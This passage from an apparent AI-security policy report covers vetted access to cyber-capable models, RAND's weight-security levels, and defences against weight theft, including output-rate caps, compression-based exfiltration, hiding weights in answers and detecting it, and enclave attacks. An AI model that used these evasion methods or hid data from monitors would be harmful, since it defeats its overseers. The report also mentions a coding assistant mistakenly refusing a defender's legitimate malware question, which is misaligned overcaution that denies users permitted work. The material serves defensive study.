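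The benchmark also can't measure how often the safeguards obstruct legitimate defenders, because all ten challenges are attacks. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that in the spring Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused its writer's request to explain the installation script of a computer worm that targeted Claude Code. Defense Access now covers malware analysis, although Anthropic warns approved users that they may still run into mistaken blocks. A matching test on 50 defensive tasks would give a first estimate of how often these occur.

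### Monitoring and zero data retention

Classifiers check each request as it arrives, but some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic therefore requires members of its programme to let it keep their data and, by default, to let people review what its automated systems flag.

This conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer keeps no record of a customer's requests or the model's answers. Security teams have an unusually good reason to want it, because their conversations with the model may describe flaws they have not yet fixed, and anyone who stole the records could use those flaws to break into their systems.

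At first, Anthropic told customers with zero data retention to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Since October, organisations with an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models have been able to use the programme without retention. The December rules allow use without retention only for internal work, and defensive products for customers require retention.

Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support human review of flagged requests, so Anthropic has restricted the programme there to organisations with an exemption. Rather oddly, these organisations get looser safeguards while Anthropic keeps no record of what they do. Anthropic may well have good reasons to trust them, but it would be less likely to notice if it were wrong.

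The planned solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible customers will store the data in cloud systems they control. Anthropic had expected it in the autumn, but it was still not generally available in early December. Keeping the records with the customer makes Anthropic a less attractive target for thieves. How useful monitoring remains depends on what Anthropic can inspect after a warning and whether a dishonest customer could delete or alter the records first.

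For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also added monitoring specific to cyber tasks and checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has authority to do. By default, API requests must come from approved networks, so a stolen password is of little use outside them.

### Stolen access and withdrawn access

OpenAI also requires a physical security key for its most capable cyber models. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* gives the reasoning of the login-standards body that OpenAI recently joined, which is that nobody can copy such a key or trick its owner into typing it into a fake website. Criminals would therefore find it harder to take over approved accounts and resell them. (The alliance promotes this technology, but the argument is sound.)

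A short list of customers is not enough protection. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had offered the model only to selected organisations. Each of those organisations has its own employees, suppliers and computer systems, so even about 50 partners offer many ways in. This kind of breach is easier to contain than the LLaMA leak, because Anthropic can close the account or connection that an intruder used.

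Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving customers without approval is also grounds for removal. Anthropic has sole discretion over these decisions, which lets it act fast in an emergency, but a security firm could lose an important tool in the middle of a contract because of a mistaken flag. A developer could reduce that risk by suspending only the flagged user or workspace while it investigates.

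### What the defenders found, and what they fixed

Anthropic says that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. Its own scanning of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. Anthropic or its partners have rated over 33,000 of the total high or critical severity.

The figure of 129,000 comes from a survey to which only 33 organisations supplied data, according to Punto Informatico's Italian news report *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

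That estimate is plausible but uncertain. The 33 organisations found an average of about 3,900 flaws each, and Glasswing had roughly 200 members by the summer. If the others had found as many, the total would be about six times the reported figure. But the organisations that answered may be those with the most to report, and three quarters of the members joined only in June. A few very large companies could also account for most of the 129,000, in which case the average would be a poor estimate of what other members found.

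The survey cannot show how many of these flaws the partners would have found anyway, but Firefox provides a partial comparison. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview's help, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The two searches may have differed in effort as well as in the model, but effort alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

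Some independent evidence also suggests that the flaws are real. In the spring, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan produced 23,019 findings, and outside security firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 they checked.

Repairs have been much slower. By October, software makers had released over 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, that would be about 7% of everything found. In May, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, or 14%. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, so some of that backlog was recent. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures because they could not keep up.

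In Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular warned that the companies that have to install the patches would struggle next. He predicted that suppliers would issue security advisories faster than many companies could handle them.

On these figures, giving maintainers more people and better repair tools would now help more than giving the model to more people who search for flaws. Both companies have started to fund this. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, and OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. OpenAI also sends proposed patches with its reports, which saves maintainers some work.

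OpenAI's own results are harder to assess. The company said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. International Business Times Australia counted 588 of the Linux flaws as previously unknown, whereas Newsbricks described all 948 as known. News reports also disagree about whether developers had finished patching the flaws. Until someone outside OpenAI has checked these numbers, they are better evidence of the model's ability to write exploits than of how much safer Linux has become.

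### Broad access or a narrow start

OpenAI argued from the beginning that as many defenders as possible should have the tools before attackers use similar ones at scale. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Anthropic wanted to start with organisations whose software many others depend on, and expand access as its safeguards improved. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* still said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough for general release.

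The disagreement is partly about which flaws matter most. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who will never have access to Mythos. A few dozen well-chosen partners can protect a very large number of users this way. But no partner will find the mistakes in a particular hospital's network or in software that a small company wrote for itself. Only local defenders can find those, and they need their own access to do it.

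According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch reported that some researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This complaint is weaker for the most capable models, because open-weight models still trail them by months, but it will become stronger as open-weight models improve.

Companies that sell AI models decide which security firms get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called this a new centre of power in the industry. Published criteria, such as Anthropic's list of accepted evidence, limit that power a little because a rejected firm can see what it lacks, and an independent appeals process would limit it more.

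In practice the two programmes have become much more alike. Anthropic's had about 50 organisations in April and now has a tier that individuals can join with a paid plan and a passport. OpenAI still admits thousands of people to its programme but gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a few customers at first. Both now have a wide tier for defensive work and a narrow one for offensive work, require strong logins, and release their most capable cyber models in stages.

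Some differences remain. Anthropic bars individuals from its offensive tiers, whereas OpenAI accepts approved individuals as well as organisations in its Daybreak tiers, according to SecurityBrief UK. Anthropic also has a separate top tier for critical infrastructure, while OpenAI has added limits on GPT-6 Cyber requests that could severely harm such systems. The best evidence for choosing between the two approaches would be how often each company's approved users misuse their access, but neither figure is public.

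### Life-science programmes

OpenAI also has to decide which customers to trust with its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind. As in cybersecurity, the basic method is to check users, loosen the safeguards for those who pass, and monitor what they do. But permissions granted for cybersecurity work don't extend to biology. Anthropic states that its Cyber Verification Program changes only its cyber safeguards, so even a Specialized member gets no extra help with restricted biology.

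This separation is sensible because the evidence for trusting somebody differs between the fields. A penetration tester can show that a system's owner agreed to the attack, and a mistake usually affects only that system. Nobody can consent on behalf of everyone an engineered virus might infect, and biologists can't count on a fix within weeks. A life-science programme therefore has to rely more on the institution that oversees the project, and has less room to admit people first and correct its mistakes afterwards.

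## Deciding which attackers the weights must withstand

Access tiers control only people who use a model through its developer's servers. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When a Fable 5 user asks certain questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's safeguards send the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Someone who stole the weights would have the full model without these safeguards, and there would be no identity check and no account for Anthropic to close. The thief could also fine-tune the model to remove any remaining refusals.

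Theft also saves nearly all the cost of building a model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND puts the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), so a million words would cost under $7.

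Stolen access is much easier to deal with than stolen weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and that nobody took any weights.

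### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes by the attackers' resources. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which classes of attack a system should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the theft of know-how, uses the same classes and levels.

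| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation, up to | Typical requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | A second proof of identity at login; a log of who accesses the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers; outside security reviews |
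| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money but trusted access | Access only through software that makes copying hard; a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, and state infrastructure | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors |
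| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, and infrastructure built over decades | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those serving users; supervision of everyone with access |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

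SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer that meets SL2 might keep out a skilled outsider but still lose the weights to a disgruntled engineer.

The choice between SL4 and SL5 depends on how much a state wants the model. The leading states can each mount more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful at the highest priority. SL4 is therefore adequate only if no leading state makes stealing the weights one of its highest priorities. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

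### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. It divides them into nine categories, which fall into six broader groups:

- Fifteen vectors involve ordinary software and logins, including unrepaired flaws, stolen passwords and extra copies of the weights on less secure machines.
- Five are specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software and distillation of the model from its answers.
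- Three involve eavesdropping or reaching networks that have no internet connection.
- Seven are physical, and range from entering a building to a military takeover.
- Three use the developer's suppliers of equipment, software or services.
- Five depend on people, for instance through bribery, extortion or getting a spy hired.

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. RAND warns that strong protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine categories gives an attacker an independent 5% chance of success in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 37%. Eliminating one category lowers that only to 34%, so a developer gains little by perfecting its software defences while neglecting suppliers and staff.

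### How much the estimates rest on judgement

To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND asked its experts how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score roughly represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 security. If a vector targeted a particular defence, the experts assumed the company had it. An attack counted as successful if it moved the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take more steps.

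RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it counters. On eight vectors, the three weaker classes of attacker scored 1 and at least one of the state classes scored higher. Defences against those eight are therefore unnecessary at SL3 but needed at SL4 or SL5.

The scores are partly based on evidence. RAND looked for real cases of each vector and rejected any claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done. But most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave a range or a remark instead of a number. RAND circulated draft scores, held workshops and settled on what it calls a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

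The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical entry, suppliers, attackers recruiting staff, and what states can do. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer can therefore rely on the requirements for SL1 and SL2 with some confidence, but should treat SL4 and SL5 as rough guides. RAND thinks its estimates are more likely to understate the threat than overstate it, because most state attacks never become public.

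The estimates also date from before AI models could do much of an attacker's work. At roughly $1,000 each, GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks would just about fit the budget of RAND's lowest class of attacker. Attacking a browser falls far short of stealing a frontier model's weights, but RAND defines its classes largely by people, time and money, and attackers can now do more with each of these than they could in 2024. A developer applying the scale today should probably assume that every class is somewhat stronger than RAND's experts assumed.

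### From a capability rating to a security level

RAND does not say which models need which level. The owner has to start from the model's rating and ask who would want to steal the model and what they could do with it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends calibrating security to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime.

The table applies this reasoning to models like those discussed earlier. The levels in it are illustrations, not assignments by RAND or any developer.

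| Model | Likely thieves | What theft would give them | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-interaction tool with open weights | None | Nothing, because anyone can download it | No protection against copying |
| Gene-therapy model that designs AAV variants | A commercial rival; possibly a skilled attacker | The chance to fine-tune it privately on a dangerous virus | SL2, rising to SL3 if it works on such a virus |
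| General model that helps novices make known weapons | Criminals, terrorists, an insider who wants to publish it | Help without refusals or monitoring | SL3 |
| Model that can attack well-defended networks or automate AI research | States | New attack tools or a large research lead | SL4, or SL5 if a leading state is likely to make it a priority |

Whoever steals a model's weights may not be the one who misuses them. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps novices, and a lone insider may be unable to afford the processors to run it. But either could publish or sell the weights, as the LLaMA leak showed. If a model is dangerous in a novice's hands, its owner therefore has to consider everyone who might publish or sell the weights, including people who don't plan to use the model themselves.

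Secrecy can also matter less once an open-weight model has the same dangerous abilities, because stealing the older weights then adds little to the risk of misuse. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, argues that developers should maintain their defences even then, because a rival state might want to sabotage a model as well as copy it. That is a sound reason to protect a model in use, but RAND designed its levels around theft, so a developer worried about sabotage needs further measures.

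### What the developers have committed to

Anthropic's commitments have changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated a 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in the same month as that policy.

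ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 differ in which insiders they cover. According to EgoistAI's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, Version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as senior as a member of the research team.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the old promise with two lists. The first covers what it plans to do regardless of other companies, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4 appears only on the second list. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic reasoned that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that it is safe, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

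OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) ties security to its High and Critical thresholds. It requires the company to have adequate safeguards before deploying a High model and while developing a Critical one. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that High triggers security controls but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework by 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Containment mainly keeps a model from escaping, so it is only part of what protects the weights from theft.

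Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework has matched capability thresholds to recommended RAND levels since February 2025.

| Developer | Threshold | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections |
| | Replacing scarce experts in making novel weapons | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry |
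| | Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Projects to explore extreme security, and close internal monitoring; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High | Security controls |
| | Critical | Safeguards during development, not yet specified |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Serious help with weapons or cyberattacks | About SL2 recommended |
| | Speeding up AI research | About SL3 recommended |
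| | Automating AI research | About SL4 recommended |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend their highest security level for models that automate AI research, presumably because states would want those models most. Google DeepMind's recommendation of SL2 for models with weapons capabilities looks low, since SL2 doesn't cover insider threats and a single leak could make the model available to anyone. None of the three companies unconditionally promises in these documents to reach SL4 by a particular date.

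### The levels laboratories have reached

Anthropic has published the most about its own progress. Its roadmap, as updated in October 2026, describes its model weights as highly protected against theft by most attackers, but the company says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. It aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. But it also thinks it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The models could therefore be worth a state's effort to steal for several months before the improvements are complete.

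The company has also tested what extreme security would involve. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company postponed an inventory of the necessary parts from May to September to work on more general improvements. By October it had built a prototype, but not the matching physical security, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

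In its 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed a significant risk for that model, but said the same standard would be insufficient for more capable models.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated, as an outsider, that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She had no public data to base this on, and she co-leads a task force that wants American laboratories to be able to adopt SL5. The estimate is useful because she has contact with the companies, but it is a personal judgement and more than a year old.

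No outside auditor appears to have published a finding that any of the three companies has reached a particular RAND level. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly annual outside review, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not how well they work. An outsider can therefore more easily verify whether Anthropic wrote a required report than whether a criminal group could steal Mythos 5.

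Known breaches give some indirect evidence of how secure model weights are. In March 2026, researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files on public web addresses, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. These cases show that well-funded companies still make basic mistakes and fail to stop insiders. Developers usually guard weights more closely than draft web pages, so the cases do not show that the weights were equally exposed. But the absence of a known theft is not very reassuring, since a capable state could copy the weights without anyone noticing.

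### Whether security should come first

Supporters of putting security first point out that security added after a theft cannot protect the stolen weights. Weights are also worth stealing before release, since a state might prefer an unreleased model that is better than anything it can buy. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, published in The Cipher Brief, cites a 150% rise in China-linked hacking in 2024. RAND notes that some of the SL5 measures may take years, partly because they require new kinds of data centre. A developer that waits to start this work until a test reveals a dangerous capability will already hold weights it cannot protect.

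Anthropic replies that stopping alone could make things worse, because if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Critics see this as going back on a promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees presenting the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi approves of the company naming SL4 and recommending protection against insiders up to the chief executive.

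Part of the disagreement is about how much security slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the first two levels have little effect on daily work, that the constraints become noticeable at the third, and that the top two would probably reshape how an organisation operates. They studied the protection of know-how, which restricts staff more than guarding a central file does. Thiergart thinks that dividing information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. She adds that American laboratories depend heavily on foreign staff, for whom government clearance is too slow, and that few engineers would move to a remote data centre.

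The argument from competition does not always favour weaker security, because a theft can also destroy a lead. Suppose a developer is L months ahead, and strict security slows its research by a fraction s for T months but lowers the chance of a theft that would wipe out the lead by d. Counting only the race, security is worthwhile if:

s × T < d × L

Suppose the lead is six months and a year of strict security lowers the chance of theft by 30 percentage points. The right-hand side is then 1.8 months, so security protects the lead as long as it slows research by less than 15%. Counting the harm from misuse after a theft would justify a larger slowdown. The real numbers are hard to find. Anthropic has been running work in its prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, but its roadmap gives no result.

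On this reasoning, there is a strong case for reaching SL3 before training a dangerous model, since the measures exist and a company can adopt them without overhauling how it works. The case for waiting until SL5 is weaker, because nobody yet knows how to run a commercial service at that level and the wait could last years. Whether to wait for SL4 is harder to decide, but a developer that expects to need it within two years should start on the slow measures now, whether or not it pauses training.

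### Small developers and universities

SL3 is demanding for a small group because it requires both continuous testing by skilled outsiders and security staff who have dealt with advanced attackers. In its policy, Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and its June 2026 proposal (Anthropic, 2026) uses a threshold of more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. That would exempt every university, including one with a biological tool at NTI's level 4. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train, but specialised biology tools are arguably already cheap enough to justify one.

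RAND's advice also suits small models less well. RAND assumed that weights would fill terabytes, making them slow to copy and easier to monitor. At ten megabytes per second, copying two terabytes out of a network would take more than two days. A biological model with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take a little over three minutes and fit on a phone. Limits on data transfer therefore protect a small model much less, and its owner has to rely more on restricting who can access it.

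A university laboratory can get some of the security it needs by using a large cloud provider, because modern platforms come with many basic protections. Its students, visitors and shared computers will still be security risks. If its tool needs SL3, the laboratory would do better to place the weights with a host that already meets that level, and to arrange this before training begins.

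## Protecting the weights in storage and in use

A security level has to cover every copy of the weights, and a large model has many copies. During training, the developer periodically saves the weights in files called checkpoints so that it can restart the run after a failure. Each checkpoint is a working model. The developer later archives some checkpoints and loads the finished weights onto the servers that handle users' requests, often in several data centres. Thiergart said in May 2025 that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND's SL2 forbids.

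### From the training cluster to the serving machines

The right controls depend on who or what needs to read the weights in each place.

| Place | What needs to read the weights | Most useful controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Training software, almost constantly | Only approved programs may run; encrypted links between processors; prompt deletion of old checkpoints |
| Archive | Nothing, most of the time | Encryption with the keys held elsewhere; approval by two people; a log of every opening |
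| Research machines | Experiments on the model's internals | Tools that run experiments without exposing the file; screening of staff |
| Serving machines | Software that answers users | A narrow interface for requests and answers; limits on outgoing data; checks on the answers |

Deleting unneeded copies is the cheapest of these measures, and it also leaves fewer places to guard.

Encryption protects an archive only if a thief cannot take the key with the file. Developers can keep keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request without revealing it. If the device requires approval from two people, a lone insider cannot open the archive. This requirement fails if one person tricks the other into approving, or if someone can get around it. RAND's experts were particularly worried about "break glass" access, which lets a few people reach everything in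 an emergency or for legal reasons. This access bypasses many other defences, and some of the departments that hold it know little about security.

Attackers can also impersonate the people who give approval. RAND found a criminal service that defeats ordinary two-step logins for $400 a month. Physical security keys resist this kind of phishing, and RAND includes them in SL2.

Software on training and serving machines reads the weights constantly, so requiring two people to approve each use is impractical. The developer can instead restrict which programs may run and give engineers narrow tools, such as one that restarts a failed run but cannot copy a file. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions both two-person approval and lists of permitted programs among more than 100 controls that protect its weights. Logs should record every use of the tools, and the engineers who use the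 tools should not be able to edit the logs.

Outside testers can then attack the whole route, including backups and suppliers' accounts. A clean result is limited evidence of security, because attackers may know of flaws that the testers don't. RAND cites an estimate that a median of five years passes between when someone who exploits a secret software flaw discovers it and when anyone else does.

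### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data makes a large model much slower to steal. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy it out of the network in about 4.4 hours. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 200 days, giving the owner much longer to notice it.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025. Its systems can block traffic when unusual network use suggests theft, and the company expects the limits to become low enough that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult. It says setting the limits also forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

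The owner has to set a cap for each channel, because a single cap for the whole data centre would not work. A service that emits 100,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each sends out about 35 gigabytes a day, so a 10-gigabyte cap would cut off most of its users. The owner might instead allow 40 gigabytes a day for answers to users and 1 gigabyte for logs and maintenance, and disconnect the archive from the network. Stealing the 2 terabytes would then take at least 50 days through the answers, or five and a half years through the maintenance channel.

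The cap also has to apply to all the machines together. If a thief controlled 10,000 servers, each would need to send only 200 megabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds at 1 gigabit a second. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, call for a physical limit at the boundary of the area that holds the weights. Such a limit still works if an attacker has taken over the servers undetected.

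Compression weakens these limits. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief can use compression that would be useless to a company serving customers, because the thief has time to repair the model afterwards. They compressed a small language model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then repaired it with about 0.01% as much training data as its makers had used. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They estimate that thieves could compress models by a factor of 16 to 100. The upper end is less certain because it is based partly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, not on how well those models worked after repair.

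In their model of a theft, the attacker escapes only by finishing before anyone notices. If the chance of detection is p each day and the theft takes T days:

chance of success = (1 − p)^T

The table applies this to the 2-terabyte model, with a cap of 10 gigabytes a day and an invented 1% daily chance of detection.

| Compression | Data to move | Days needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
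| None | 2,000 GB | 200 | 13% |
| 16 times | 125 GB | 12.5 | 88% |
| 100 times | 20 GB | 2 | 98% |

An owner who wants 200 days of warning, even if an attacker uses the best compression, therefore needs to cap outgoing data at 100 megabytes a day. That is far less than the answers to users take up.

The owner can also compress the model's answers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests placing copies of a weaker model, whose theft the owner could tolerate, inside and outside the protected area. Both copies make the same predictions about the next token, so the protected area only has to send the information needed to correct them. In the paper's optimistic case, this takes 0.1 bits per token. The example service would then send about 108 megabytes of answers a day, and even a thief who had compressed the weights by a factor of 100 and controlled the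 whole channel would need about 185 days to get them out.

The author gives the proposal a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence. He says he is not a security expert and doesn't fully know how much data the companies' models produce. Developers have those figures and could check the proposal themselves.

Two other measures from this research make a partial or completed theft less useful. An owner can regularly shuffle the order of a model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but means that pieces copied on different days no longer fit together. The owner can also hide a watermark in the weights. Brown and colleagues found that watermarking takes few resources and is reasonably robust, but it only helps to trace a model after it has been stolen.

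### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls a machine that serves the model can hide data in the model's answers. Where two words would fit almost equally well, one could stand for a 0 and the other for a 1. The answers would still read normally, and an accomplice with an ordinary account could collect them.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's responses. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If a trusted machine replays the request with the same seed, it should produce nearly the same answer. Rounding differences between machines cause some innocent mismatches, so the checker has to judge which mismatches are suspicious. For a 30-billion-parameter model,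 Rinberg and colleagues estimate that checking would cut the amount of data a thief could hide in the responses to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. Stealing 1 terabyte would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) first tests a simple rule, based on the earlier method, that raises an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. The rule raised false alarms on nearly every honest stream of 250 answers and missed attackers who did not know the seed. The paper then replaces the rule with a method that combines evidence across answers. This method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1% or less, as long as the model, its servers and the mix of requests do not change after calibration. It caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seed, typically within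 6 to 14 answers.

Attackers who knew the seed did better, because they could hide their changes where honest mismatches are common. On one model, a leak of about 0.03 bits per token went unnoticed for 250 answers in every simulation. Across all the example service's answers, such a leak would carry about 33 megabytes a day. Copying the full 2 terabytes of weights would take 167 years at that rate, or 20 months if they were compressed 100-fold. But a typical 256-bit encryption key would leak in only about 8,400 tokens. Checking answers can therefore protect the weights fairly well, but the owner has to protect keys by keeping them where the serving software cannot read them.

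### How a secure enclave works

A model's owner may also need protection from whoever runs the machines that hold its weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, including those at companies that host its weights, and probably could not. It does not allege a theft. Whether the argument is right depends on how well the hosts prevent staff with physical access to the machines from reading the weights, which outsiders cannot easily check.

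A secure enclave is meant to make the weights unreadable even to those staff. For an AI chip in a server, it works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the chip, where the server's own software cannot read it.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of its firmware (its built-in software) and settings, and signs the fingerprint with a protected key.
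3. The owner of the weights checks the signature from a distance and compares the fingerprint with the versions it has approved. This is remote attestation.
4. If they match, the owner sends the key for decrypting the weights in a form that only this chip can open.
5. The chip blocks the server from the relevant memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts the result before handing it back.

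The weights are encrypted on disk, on the network and on their way into the chip. They have to be decrypted inside the chip because it cannot calculate efficiently with encrypted numbers.

Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code is safe, so an approved program with a flaw still passes the check. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls the server could run permitted operations in a sequence that leaks data. The chip could block any sequence that the owner has not approved, or the owner could bundle operations into larger units and check each unit as a whole. It is still uncertain whether either approach would work for everything a laboratory does with its models.

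Protecting the weights in use seems to slow a single chip only modestly. Phala Network, a company that sells this kind of computing, tested Nvidia's H100 in 2024 and found a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model requests. Most of the slowdown came from moving encrypted data between the server and the chip. Larger models slowed down less because they do more calculation for each byte they move. But a frontier model runs on many chips, and encrypting the traffic between them could cause further slowdown that this test did not measure.

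Physical attacks are a more serious weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's main processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD enclaves and showed that forged attestations could make unprotected Nvidia chips look protected. Thiergart and colleagues note that even Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's enclave for part of their protection, and that commercial makers do not claim to stop physical attacks.

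An enclave protects weights well against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but much less well against someone who can open the server. It can also let outside evaluators work with weights they cannot copy. Against state attackers, an enclave adds to the protection of locked rooms and vetted staff but cannot replace them.

### The SL5 Standard

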